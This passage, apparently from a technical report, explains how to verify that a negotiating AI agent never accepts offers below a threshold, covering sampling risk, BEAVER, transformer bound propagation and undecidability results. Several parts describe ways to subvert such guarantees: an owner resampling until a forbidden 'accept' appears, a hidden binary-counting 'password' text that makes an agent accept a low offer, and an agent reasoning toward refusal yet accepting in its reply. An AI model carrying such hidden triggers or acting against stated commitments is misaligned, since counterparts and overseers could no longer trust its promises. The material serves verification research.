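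Top-p sampling, however, can rule out acceptance completely with a modest gap, whereas plain softmax sampling leaves some risk even with a gap of 10. Suppose there are three actions, p is 0.9, the temperature is 1 and the verifier has proved a gap of 3. Acceptance then has a probability of at most 4.7%. At most one other action can rank below it, so the two together have at most 9.5%, and the actions ranked above acceptance have more than 90%. Those higher-ranked actions are enough to reach the cutoff, so top-p sampling always removes acceptance.

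This guarantee depends on the sampler's settings as well as the weights. An owner who raises p to 1 after the proof makes the forbidden action possible again without changing the network's fingerprint, so the fingerprint should cover the settings too.

### Random demands from a continuous range

A policy that names an amount often computes a mean and adds normally distributed noise. Suppose the small bargaining network supplies the mean, whose lowest value is 0.50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. At that lowest mean, the threshold of 0.45 is 2.5 standard deviations away, and the chance of a demand below it is about 0.6%. If the mean stays at 0.50 for 20 rounds, the chance of at least one crossing is about 12%.

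The floor from earlier sections fixes this, but only if the program applies it after adding the noise:

demand = max(0.45, mean + noise).

If the floor is part of the network and the noise comes afterwards, a mean of 0.45 leads to a crossing half the time. Another option is to cut the noise off at three deviations. The verifier then has to prove that

mean − 3 × deviation ≥ 0.45,

which is a query about a weighted sum of outputs even if the network also chooses the deviation. With a deviation of 0.02, the mean must never fall below 0.51, so the small bargaining network would fail.

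### How small risks add up

If each decision crosses the threshold with probability at most p, the chance of at least one crossing in n decisions is at most

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a gap of 10 at temperature 1, this limit is about 36% over 10,000 independent decisions. At temperature 0.5, it is about 0.002%. The limit applies even if the counterpart chooses each situation after seeing the earlier moves, as long as every situation is in the input set and the agent uses fresh random numbers for each decision.

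A small increase in the gap offsets a large increase in the number of decisions. At temperature 1, a gap of 23 keeps the risk over 10,000 decisions to about one in a million, and a gap of about 28 does the same for a hundred times as many.

A tiny chance of accepting an offer below the threshold need not weaken the agent's bargaining position. In the opening example, the counterpart keeps 55 if it offers 45. A final offer of 25 would leave it with 75 if the agent accepts and 10 if the agent refuses, so the counterpart does better on average with the lower offer only if the chance of acceptance exceeds 69%. But if the counterpart can make unlimited offers without penalty, it can repeat the lower offer thousands of times before it finally offers 45. A limit on the number of rounds prevents this.

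The owner could also abuse the randomness. If it secretly wants to accept 25, it can rerun the sampler until the draw is "accept". If the chance of that is one in 22,000, this takes a computer moments, and even at 2 × 10⁻⁹ it takes only about 500 million draws on average. The two sides could prevent this by generating the random numbers jointly. A mask makes that unnecessary, because no random number then leads to a crossing.

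### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A statement such as "the chance of a crossing is below 0.1%" can refer to three different things:

- The *sampling probability* is the chance that the policy's own random draw crosses the threshold in one fixed situation.
- The *share of situations* is how often a crossing is possible, or likelier than some stated limit, when situations come from a particular distribution.
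- The *confidence* of an estimate is how often the estimation method would give a correct statement if someone repeated it with new samples.

Suppose one policy always crosses in one situation out of 10,000 and never crosses elsewhere, while another has a one in 10,000 chance of crossing in every situation. Tests on random situations would find crossings at the same rate in both. But a counterpart who can choose the situation can make the first policy cross every time, and the second only about once in 10,000 attempts.

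Testers often use the *rule of three*: if n independent trials produce no crossing, the crossing rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of no crossing in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a crossing support an upper limit of 0.1%. A proved gap of 10 gives a limit of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, which would take about 66,000 trials without a crossing to support by testing. A limit of 2 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 1.5 billion.

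The rule fails against a counterpart who picks the situation, because it limits the crossing rate only for situations drawn in the same way as the tests. The policy described earlier, for example, crosses its threshold only in a box filling a hundred-millionth of the input space. A million tests without a crossing would correctly put its crossing rate below 3 in a million, but a counterpart who finds the box gets a crossing every time. Repeating the test in one fixed situation limits the probability that the policy samples a crossing there, but leaves every other situation untested.

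In *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) carry a distribution over the inputs through the network layer by layer instead of drawing samples. If both inputs of the small bargaining network were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, an exact calculation of this kind would give a demand of 0.70 in half of all situations and 0.50 in an eighth. Zhang and Wiklicky describe the approach as addressing the average case rather than the safe, worst case. In a negotiation, the counterpart also influences the input distribution.

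### Bounding the risk over a whole negotiation

Bacci and Parker's method puts an upper bound on the probability that the policy reaches a failure state within k steps, for every possible starting state. The user specifies the failure states, k and an acceptable failure probability. The probability of failure within k steps is 1 from a failure state. From any other state, it is the average of the probabilities of failure within k − 1 steps from each possible next state, weighted by how likely the policy is to move there.

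There are infinitely many states, so the method sorts them into groups. For each group, a MILP solver finds lower and upper limits on the probability of each action. The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model whose transitions have ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Bacci and Parker prove that the worst-case probability of failure in this model is never below the true probability.

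Suppose a policy's chance of accepting a forbidden offer is at most 0.1% in each of the first nine rounds and at most 1% in the tenth. The limit for the whole negotiation is then about 1.9%. If the model put all ten rounds in one group, the 1% limit would apply to every round, and the overall limit would be about 9.6%. Groups that are too broad make the limits useless, so the method uses samples to decide which groups to split. The limit is valid whatever the samples show, but they affect how tight it is.

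The method also needs a model of the environment, which in Bacci and Parker's work returns a single next state for each action. A negotiation would need a model that allows the counterpart to respond in any permitted way. For a threshold promise, it is simpler to prove one limit that holds in every situation and use the formula for n decisions, though the result may be looser. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists the build-up of risk and the probability of rare events over long horizons among the field's open problems.

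### Using samples in place of part of a proof

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) presents PT-LiRPA, which uses random sampling to verify networks that make no random choices themselves. Linear relaxation needs a range for each hidden unit, and the guaranteed ranges are often too wide. PT-LiRPA runs the network on random inputs and uses the lowest and highest values recorded for each unit as its range.

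In a worked example with two inputs and two hidden layers, the true minimum output is −33.0. The lower limit is −56 with intervals, −42 with CROWN, and −34.4 with CROWN using ranges from 10,000 samples. On seven image classifiers, PT-LiRPA certified input changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN could, with at least 99% confidence, and the sampling added less than a second. Sampling wouldn't help the small bargaining network, because its ranges are already exact.

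Sampled ranges can be too narrow, so the output limit isn't proven. The basic guarantee is that the limit holds, with a chosen confidence, for at least a chosen fraction of inputs, such as 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% could contain the inputs an opponent would look for.

A stronger version widens each range by a correction based on the gaps between the most extreme samples. Its guarantee covers every input, but it assumes that the values thin out in a regular way near their extremes, and an owner might be able to design a network that breaks this assumption. The correction can be too small even when the network wasn't designed to defeat it. In the worked example, applying the correction directly to the output gave an upper limit of 18.83, below the true maximum of 18.89. Combining the corrected ranges with CROWN gave a valid limit of 24.3.

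If an owner used PT-LiRPA to establish the gap of 10, the 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ limit on the sampling probability would hold only with the stated confidence.

### Measuring the region where a policy crosses

Another group of methods finds the set of inputs that lead to a given output. For a bargaining policy, this could be the inputs for which it crosses its threshold or those for which it does not. Finding the set exactly is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT problem.

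In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) compared four methods for finding the inputs that lead a network to give one particular piece of advice. They used VCAS, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. In the table, coverage is the share of these inputs that the method found, and error is the share of its results that are wrongly included.

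| Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |

ε-ProVe comes from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023). It guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that violations make up no more than a chosen fraction of the points it classes as safe. RF-ProVe, the newest of the four, trains many small decision trees on 20,000 sampled inputs and collects the boxes that appear to contain only correct points. It then tests each box that has too few samples on about 1,400 new points and discards the box if any of them fails. Without this retest, the error on two harder control tasks rose from 0.3% to about 3.5%.

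ε-ProVe is fast, but the region it marks as safe can contain crossings. If an owner used it to map where its policy does not cross the threshold, an error of 0.02% would mean that the policy crosses in one part in 5,000 of the supposedly safe region. The owner would do better to wait 13 seconds for PREMAP, whose boxes contain no crossings, and promise only that the policy will not cross the threshold inside them. PREMAP does less well on harder problems. On a task where one aircraft has to rejoin another in formation, it found 78.7% of the region in 656 seconds, while RF-ProVe found 90.08% in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%. An owner can still use the faster estimates to decide where to retrain its policy.

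### BEAVER: bounding what a language model will reply

A language model writes its reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a softmax over its whole vocabulary, so under plain sampling almost any reply has a nonzero probability, including one that accepts 25. A mask is hard to apply because an acceptance can be worded in so many ways.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that calculates guaranteed limits on the probability that a model's reply to a given prompt has a certain property. A separate program, the *oracle*, checks each complete reply. For a bargaining agent, it would check whether the reply offers or accepts less than 45.

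BEAVER stores partial replies in a tree, the *token trie*, where each branch adds a token. A partial reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The ends of the branches form the *frontier*, which contains complete replies that pass the check, complete replies that fail it and unresolved text. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved text. If it is incomplete, BEAVER runs the model once to get every possible next token, and if it is complete, the oracle checks it.

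Suppose the prompt contains an offer of 44, and the model starts its reply with "No" (90%), "Deal" (6%) or "Maybe" (4%). After "No", it stops (80%), adds "thanks" (15%) or adds "problem" (5%). The reply always ends after "Deal", "No thanks" or "No problem". "Deal" and "No problem" both accept the offer, so both count as crossings.

| Reply checked | Probability | Result | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
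| "No" | 72% | keeps the threshold | 0–28% |
| "No thanks" | 13.5% | keeps the threshold | 0–14.5% |
| "Deal" | 6% | crosses | 6–14.5% |
| "No problem" | 4.5% | crosses | 10.5–14.5% |

The remaining 4% covers all replies that start with "Maybe". The limits are valid after every step, so a user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that expands one partial reply per model run can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer runs.

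In tests, BEAVER checked five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, with replies of at most 16 or 32 tokens. A prompt counted as risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of a bad reply exceeded 10%, and as safe if it proved that the chance was at most 10%. On toxicity, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier that draws whole replies at random, and ran the model less than a quarter as often. On insecure code, it identified only 1.2 times as many. Each prompt took about two minutes.

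These results are much more useful for showing that an agent is unsafe than for showing that it is safe. A prompt counts as "safe" here even if up to one reply in ten contains a violation, and many prompts remained undecided even by that standard. For Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code, 120 prompts were risky, 19 were safe and 161 were undecided. Proving a crossing probability below 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ would require checking almost all of the unlikely replies, and their number grows quickly with reply length.

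Each guarantee covers one given prompt, the model's raw probabilities at temperature 1 and a maximum reply length. It doesn't cover an agent that uses top-p sampling or another temperature, although the same kind of search should work on those probabilities too. (BEAVER uses top-p and top-k to shorten its own search, but it counts the discarded probability as unresolved, so its limits remain valid.)

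Wadhwa and colleagues drew a random sample from a large set of adversarial prompts. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in the email set give each model more than a 10% chance of leaking an address. This result includes all three kinds of probability, with 10% as the sampling probability, 42% as the share of situations and 95% as the confidence. In a negotiation, though, the counterpart writes part of the prompt and can pick the worst one, out of far too many to check individually.

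Wadhwa and colleagues also tested two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On the coding task, when the draft code in the reasoning passed the check, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse a toxic request, BEAVER certified the answer as risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. A bargaining agent may therefore decide in its private reasoning to reject 44 and still accept it in its reply, so the oracle has to check the reply itself.

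## How far verifiers get with transformer networks

An agent that negotiates in words usually runs on a *transformer*, the type of network behind almost all current language models. BEAVER bounds the probability that such a model gives a bad reply to one given prompt, and does so by running the model many times. Bound propagation could in principle give a guarantee for every input in a region, as it does for small ReLU networks. For transformers, it has so far covered only very small regions, and only in small models or single parts of larger ones.

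A transformer that outputs only a number doesn't need to be verified, because its owner can add the same floor as before. Verification is difficult when the offer is part of a text, because the verifier has to trace the input's effect all the way to the model's choice of words.

### What a transformer computes

GPT-2 is a common test case. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters and works as follows:

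1. It splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with an *embedding*, a learned list of 768 numbers.
2. The embeddings pass through twelve blocks. In each, the attention part works across tokens, and the ordinary layers then process one token at a time. Both parts add their results to the numbers they received.
3. After the last block, the model gives a score to each of the 50,257 tokens that could come next.

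For each token, attention computes three lists of numbers: a *query* q, a *key* k and a *value* v. The score that token i gives to token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and d is their length (64 in GPT-2). Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. Token i then receives the weighted average of the values,

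wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₙvₙ.

Each block of the smallest GPT-2 runs twelve of these calculations, called *heads*, side by side.

A verifier might have to show that "No" remains the highest-scoring next token for every input near the prompt "I offer 44". These inputs usually form a box in which each number in each embedding can differ from its original value by at most a small amount, ε.

### Multiplying two unknowns

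A ReLU network multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights. Attention multiplies uncertain queries by uncertain keys, and then uncertain weights by uncertain values. If x lies between a and b, and y between c and d, then

min(ac, ad, bc, bd) ≤ xy ≤ max(ac, ad, bc, bd).

These limits are exact when x and y vary independently, but queries and keys don't, because the model computes both from the same text. A toy layer that replaces x with x(2 − x), where x starts between 0.99 and 1.01, shows the effect.

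| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 to 1.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.9999 to 1 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.99999999 to 1 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 4 | almost exactly 1 | 0.85 to 1.17 |
| 6 | almost exactly 1 | 0.46 to 1.74 |
| 8 | almost exactly 1 | −1.82 to 5.04 |

The real output settles at 1, but the computed range doubles in width with each of the first seven layers and then grows faster. Interval arithmetic treats x and 2 − x as unrelated, so the range includes cases where both are large at once.

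Straight lines do better. Since x − a and y − c are never negative, their product isn't either, which gives

xy ≥ cx + ay − ac.

For the first toy layer, this line gives a lower limit of 0.9999, which is exact. When the verifier also uses the matching line from the opposite corner of the box, the largest error is (b − a)(d − c)/4. Halving both ranges therefore divides the error by four, which makes small regions much easier than large ones. But each GPT-2 score adds up 64 products, each with its own error. Splitting also helps less than it does with a ReLU, because a ReLU split at its bend becomes two straight pieces with no error, while a product stays curved however finely the verifier splits it.

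A verifier can also keep the products as they are. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of zonotope whose terms can be products of the parameters, so the score formula remains exact. But multiplying two of these zonotopes multiplies their numbers of terms. Two with 100 terms each give 10,000, and multiplying two of that size gives 100 million. The method therefore has to keep only the largest terms and replace the rest with a conservative error margin.

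### Dividing by an unknown

Softmax divides by a sum that involves every score, so each weight depends on all the scores. Suppose an attention head attends to two earlier messages, one suggesting a demand of 0.50 and the other a demand of 0.70. If each score can be anything from −1 to 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88.

A verifier that treats the weights separately has to allow 0.12 for both, which gives a demand of about 0.14 and no proof of the 0.45 threshold. In reality the weights sum to 1, so when one is 0.12 the other is 0.88. The lowest possible demand is

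0.88 × 0.50 + 0.12 × 0.70 ≈ 0.52,

which proves the promise. Zhang, Huang and colleagues build this constraint into their method. It takes little computation: give every token its minimum weight, then hand out the remaining weight to the lowest values first.

*Layer normalisation* also involves division. It keeps a token's numbers on a steady scale by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If the verifier can only bound the standard deviation between 0.1 and 1, the result is uncertain by a factor of ten.

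Normalisation also stops the ranges from growing without limit, because the squares of the normalised numbers must add up to the length of the list. In a list of 768 numbers, none can exceed √767, or about 27.7, before a learned rescaling, however loose the earlier bounds were. But a typical normalised number is around 1 in size, so a range from −27.7 to 27.7 is too wide to prove much.

A simpler approach calculates a limit on how much the whole network can magnify a change in its input. It multiplies the blocks' *Lipschitz constants*, each of which is the most that one block can magnify a change. If each of twelve blocks can at most triple a change, the limit for the network is 3¹², or about 531,000. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) says that such limits "compound pessimistically across layers". The paper also says that training a model to have small constants is a poor remedy,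 because it stops attention from focusing sharply on the tokens that matter.

### Results on small transformers and on GPT-2

Shi, Zhang and colleagues derived linear bounds for transformers in 2020. Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues used zonotopes in 2021. ZonoGPT (Duong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) proposes a way to represent sets of values for large GPT models.

VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark has two tiny networks, one with two layers and the other with three. Each layer has three attention heads, and the networks have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their tokens are square patches of a small photograph, 4 per image in one network and 16 in the other. The verifier has to prove that no change of up to 1/255 in the colour values alters the classification. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators, the α,β-CROWN team, made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers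 are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with *batch normalisation*, which uses fixed numbers after training, so the verifier doesn't have to handle division by an uncertain value. Both networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tested their method on models up to GPT-2. Most of their tests check whether a single attention head gives the most weight to the same token throughout the region. The others check whether the whole model gives the same answer throughout the region. The table compares the share of cases that their method certified with the share in which a search for counterexamples found none. BERT-tiny is a language model with two blocks and a width of 128.

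| Model | What has to stay the same | ε | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | top token, second block | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | top token, first block | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | top token, second block | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million | top token, second block | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny | classification of a sentence | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
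| GPT-2, 124 million | next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | next token, among all 50,257 | 0.002 | 40.0% | not given |

Older methods did much worse on GPT-2's second block. Plain intervals certified 26.9% of cases. CROWN certified only 0.2% because its linear bounds for softmax became extremely loose. Even the new kind of zonotope certified nothing when propagated through the network step by step. Zhang, Huang and colleagues got their results by approximating all the earlier blocks with a single linear function around the prompt, plus an error term.

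That error term weakens the guarantee. Only the first-block results are strict proofs. For the rest, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. A search across 450 combinations of input and ε found no case where this failed, which is good evidence but not the proof that the other side of a negotiation asked for. A guaranteed error term exists, but on a four-layer test transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate.

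The regions are also very small. Zhang, Huang and colleagues calculate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The box around "I offer 44" therefore contains only slightly distorted versions of that message's embeddings, which a counterpart who types text cannot send. Even "I offer 43" is outside the box. The inputs in the second-block tests on GPT-2 were only eight tokens long, too short for most messages in a negotiation.

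Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tried a more meaningful region, which contains five paraphrases of a sentence and the points between them, and is up to 3,500 times as wide as the small box. In the first block of BERT-tiny, the verifier certified every case for both heads on the small box. On the paraphrase region, it certified only 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other, depending on the sentence.

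### One block at a time

A verifier might avoid the build-up of errors by treating each block as a separate problem. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose the following scheme for language models:

1. Choose a box of possible values at the start of each block.
2. For each block, prove that every input in its box produces an output inside the next block's box.
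3. If all these proofs succeed, no input in the first box can lead outside the last one.

Each query then involves only one block, however deep the model is. The boxes work like the invariants for policies with memory, except that each stage has its own condition. For a bargaining agent, a final query would check that no point in the last box leads to a forbidden reply.

Ladner and Althoff have not yet made the boxes fit together. At the seventh of GPT-2's twelve blocks, the box they could handle was five times too small. They suggest using more computing time on each block, enlarging the later boxes, or retraining blocks that magnify changes too much. Enlarging a box may not help, because it widens the block's output, so the next box may have to grow too.

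Ladner and Althoff verified single layers of language models. Researchers often study a language model through a *replacement network*, which imitates one part of the model and is easier to understand. For GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the replacement can differ from the original over a region built from reworded sentences. They also report verifying replacement networks for Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. They built the regions from a sample of rewordings at each layer and did not prove that nothing outside a region can reach that layer. They conclude that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

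They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases. In those cases the prediction depends on the wording, so no verifier could prove that it stays the same. A threshold promise is less strict, since an agent may switch from "No" to "Sorry" as long as it doesn't accept. But verifying that promise requires specifying which replies count as acceptance, and a comparison between two tokens cannot capture that.

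### Building a transformer that is easier to verify

The owner of a ReLU policy can choose a network that suits the verifier, and the same is possible to some extent with transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes layer normalisation from GPT-2-style models and replaces softmax with *sparsemax*, which also produces weights that sum to 1 but does so without exponentials. With two tokens, the first one's weight is

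min(1, max(0, (1 + s₁ − s₂)/2)).

This formula is piecewise linear, so a ReLU verifier can represent it exactly. It also gives exactly zero weight to any token whose score is far enough below the highest, which removes that token's value from the calculation.

These changes remove the divisions but leave the products of queries and keys, and of weights and values. The paper's result for GPT-2 itself concerns a *circuit*, the part of the model that carries out one task. The paper makes the circuit verifiable by substituting programs that a solver can check. For a bargaining agent, a proof about the circuit that handles offers would be useful only if nothing outside the circuit could affect the reply.

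### Why the number of parameters misleads

Years ago, verifiers could already handle a network with more parameters than GPT-2. VNN-COMP has a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But VGG-16 consists of ReLUs, fixed weights and units that take a maximum, and is not a transformer. Each of the benchmark's 18 queries concerns one image, and the permitted changes range from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. If only one pixel can change, most of the network's units probably stay on or stay off throughout, so the network is close to a linear function over those changes.

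Another benchmark, cGAN, has networks with up to 68 million parameters, and some of the networks contain a vision transformer. Each network generates a picture of a road with a vehicle at a requested distance, then estimates the distance from the picture. It has only five inputs (the requested distance and four numbers that vary the scene), and each query confines them to small ranges. The ACAS Xu networks have only about 13,000 parameters, but Reluplex needed hours or days to check some of their properties because the queries cover wide ranges of flight conditions.

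How often verification succeeds also depends on the property being checked. With the same model and the same ε, Zhang, Huang and colleagues could certify GPT-2's next token in 90% of cases against 19 rival tokens, but in only 40% against the whole vocabulary. They attribute the drop to the cruder bound they used for the other 50,237 tokens.

safeNLP, VNN-COMP's benchmark on sentences, is easy to misread in this respect. A large language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters then sorts the sentences into two classes. The verifier checks only the small network. Any error that the language model makes in the conversion lies outside the proof.

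Model size still matters when other conditions are similar. Checking the second block took about 22 seconds per input for the smallest GPT-2 and about 2,700 seconds for GPT-2 medium, over 120 times as long, even though GPT-2 medium has less than three times as many parameters and was tested on a region half as wide. The method also certified a smaller share of cases for GPT-2 medium.

The language model from the first section that never sold below cost in testing has 30 billion parameters, about 240 times as many as the smallest GPT-2. Negotiation transcripts are also much longer than eight tokens, and the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. A 2,000-token transcript has up to 4 million pairs for every head in every block, compared with 64 for an eight-token input. Faster hardware and tighter bounds may narrow this gap, but they would not by themselves make a box around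 one prompt cover the other messages a counterpart might send.

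## Proving a promise over every possible text

The possible situations for a policy with five numerical inputs form a box, and one query can cover the whole box. For a language model, the situation is the conversation so far, a sequence of tokens, so a promise that holds "in every situation" has to hold for every sequence the counterpart could present to the model.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 positions, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer that had run the model a billion billion times per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ sequences. Most of these are gibberish, but a counterpart who finds one that makes the agent accept 25 will send it.

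### Which texts are low offers

For a numerical policy, the condition o < 45 picks out the offers that the agent must reject. A specification for text needs a rule that works out the amount from the message. Here are three ways to offer the agent 44 out of 100:

| Message | What the rule needs |
|---|---|
| "I offer 44." | a way to read digits, including forms such as "44.00" |
| "I offer forty-four." | a list of number words for every language the agent understands |
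| "You get 55% of the 80 left after costs." | multiplication, and a way to tell what the percentage refers to |

A filter that looks for numbers below 45 catches only the first message. The second has no digits, and both numbers in the third are above 45.

Write amount(m, h) for the rule, where m is the latest message and h is the conversation before it. The promise is then

the reply to m does not accept, for all h and m with amount(m, h) < 45.

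The rule needs h because the 80 may appear several messages earlier. If the 80 appears only in a spreadsheet outside the model's input, the rule should return "unclear", and the promise should forbid the agent from accepting unclear offers. The agent can ask the counterpart to restate the offer in digits, which takes one extra message.

This protects the agent only if the rule detects messages it cannot interpret. A poorly written rule would parse "I offer 46, less the usual 2" as 46. It is safer to match the whole message against a short list of known patterns and treat everything else as unclear. The specification also needs a similar rule for replies, since "No problem" can be an acceptance.

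### Testing the model without its weights

Suppose a verifier can only send texts to the model and read the replies. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* points out that, for such a verifier to be sound, the number of queries it needs in the worst case is proportional to the number of possible inputs. If it skips even one text, a model that accepts 25 after that text but otherwise behaves like an honest one would give the same replies as the honest model to every query, so the verifier would sometimes certify a model that breaks its promise.

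The two models have different weights, so a verifier that can read the weights might be able to tell them apart. The proof for the small bargaining network, for example, covered infinitely many situations with two cases. But the bound for black-box verifiers doesn't imply that a transformer's weights allow a similar shortcut. Verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, and for some classes of transformer it is impossible in general.

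### When no algorithm can decide

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text and output one number. Their question is whether any text makes the encoder output 1. If 1 stands for accepting a low offer, this is the bargaining query. The answer depends on the assumptions:

| Text length | Precision | Attention | Result |
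|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | unlimited | hardmax | undecidable |
| unlimited | grows with the logarithm of the text's length | hardmax | undecidable |
| at most n tokens | any | any | decidable, but NP-complete or harder if the class includes the encoders in the first row |
| unlimited | fixed number of bits, with position codes that repeat | softmax or hardmax | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| unlimited | fixed number of bits, with any position codes | softmax or hardmax | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

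*Undecidable* means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every encoder in the class. *Hardmax* is a simplified form of attention that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally if several tie. *NEXPTIME* is the counterpart of NP in which checking the evidence may take exponential time. NEXPTIME-hard problems, unlike NP-complete ones, have been proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

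The undecidability proof uses tiling puzzles. A puzzle gives a set of tiles, a first and a last tile, and rules about which tiles may be neighbours. The task is to fill a triangle of any size, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. Any computer program can be encoded as such a puzzle, so no algorithm can decide for every puzzle whether it has a solution. A text can list the tiles row by row. The tile below any tile in row 3 then comes three places later, so an attention head can find it from the position codes and check the rule. Sälzer and colleagues build a four-layer encoder that outputs 1 only if the text is a valid solution. A verifier that worked for every encoder could therefore decide whether any given puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

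An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If position codes repeat, any very long text that produces a 1 contains a stretch whose removal leaves the output unchanged. So if any text produces a 1, some text of at most exponential length also does, and an algorithm can stop searching at that length.

The hardness results in the table rely on hardmax, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether those results also hold for the softmax attention that real models use. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that Sälzer and other co-authors have since proved undecidability for softmax attention without position codes, when precision is finite but has no upper limit. A model that can write unlimited notes before answering is even harder to analyse, because it can carry out any computation. Changing the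 architecture may not help either, since *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves undecidability for a family of recurrent alternatives to transformers.

It is still possible in principle to verify a particular agent. A deployed model has a finite vocabulary, a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so the question is decidable by trying every text. In practice, 10⁴⁷⁰ texts are too many to try.

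The complexity of the problem with a length limit depends on how the limit is written. If a limit of 100 tokens is written as 100 strokes, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. If it is written in ordinary digits, where each extra digit multiplies the permitted length by ten, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. For a short fixed limit, then, complexity theory doesn't explain why verifiers do so much worse on transformers than on ACAS Xu. The products and divisions in attention are probably a bigger cause.

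Crossings can also be very hard to find in small transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe one that accepts a text only if the text counts in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a permitted sequence of letters between the numbers. The transformer checks each number against the one before. The shortest accepted text contains 16 numbers, and each extra binary digit doubles that count. A bluffing owner could use such a text as a password that makes the agent accept 25, and random testing would almost certainly miss it.

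### Boxes around sentences

A verifier can avoid the transformer by working on its output. The safeNLP benchmark does this with questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and with medical queries. Ladner and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Take a sentence and generate rewordings that keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking a language model for paraphrases.
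2. Use Sentence-BERT, a transformer that represents sentences as lists of numbers, to turn each rewording into a point with 30 coordinates.
3. Draw the smallest box that contains all these points.
4. Prove that a small network puts every point in the box in the correct class.

The small network has 128 hidden ReLUs and two outputs. The benchmark has 1,080 queries, each with a 20-second limit. A negotiator's owner could do the same with offers below 45, and have a fixed program refuse every message that the network classifies as such an offer.

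Every point in a box around an image is an image, but most points in a box around a sentence's embedding correspond to no sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the *embedding gap*. Because nobody can invert the embedding, it is hard to tell which sentences a box covers.

Among boxes of a fixed size drawn around single sentences, smaller ones were easier to verify but contained fewer new rewordings. Boxes built from rewordings did better on both counts, partly because of their size and partly because of their shape. Rotating a box to follow the points improves the fit further. In two dimensions, if the points lie close to the diagonal of a square with sides of 1, an upright box has an area of 1, while a tilted box 0.1 wide has an area of about 0.14. Training the network on these regions also made more of them verifiable.

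Sentences with a different meaning can also fall inside the box. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to reword a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If that sentence falls inside the verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

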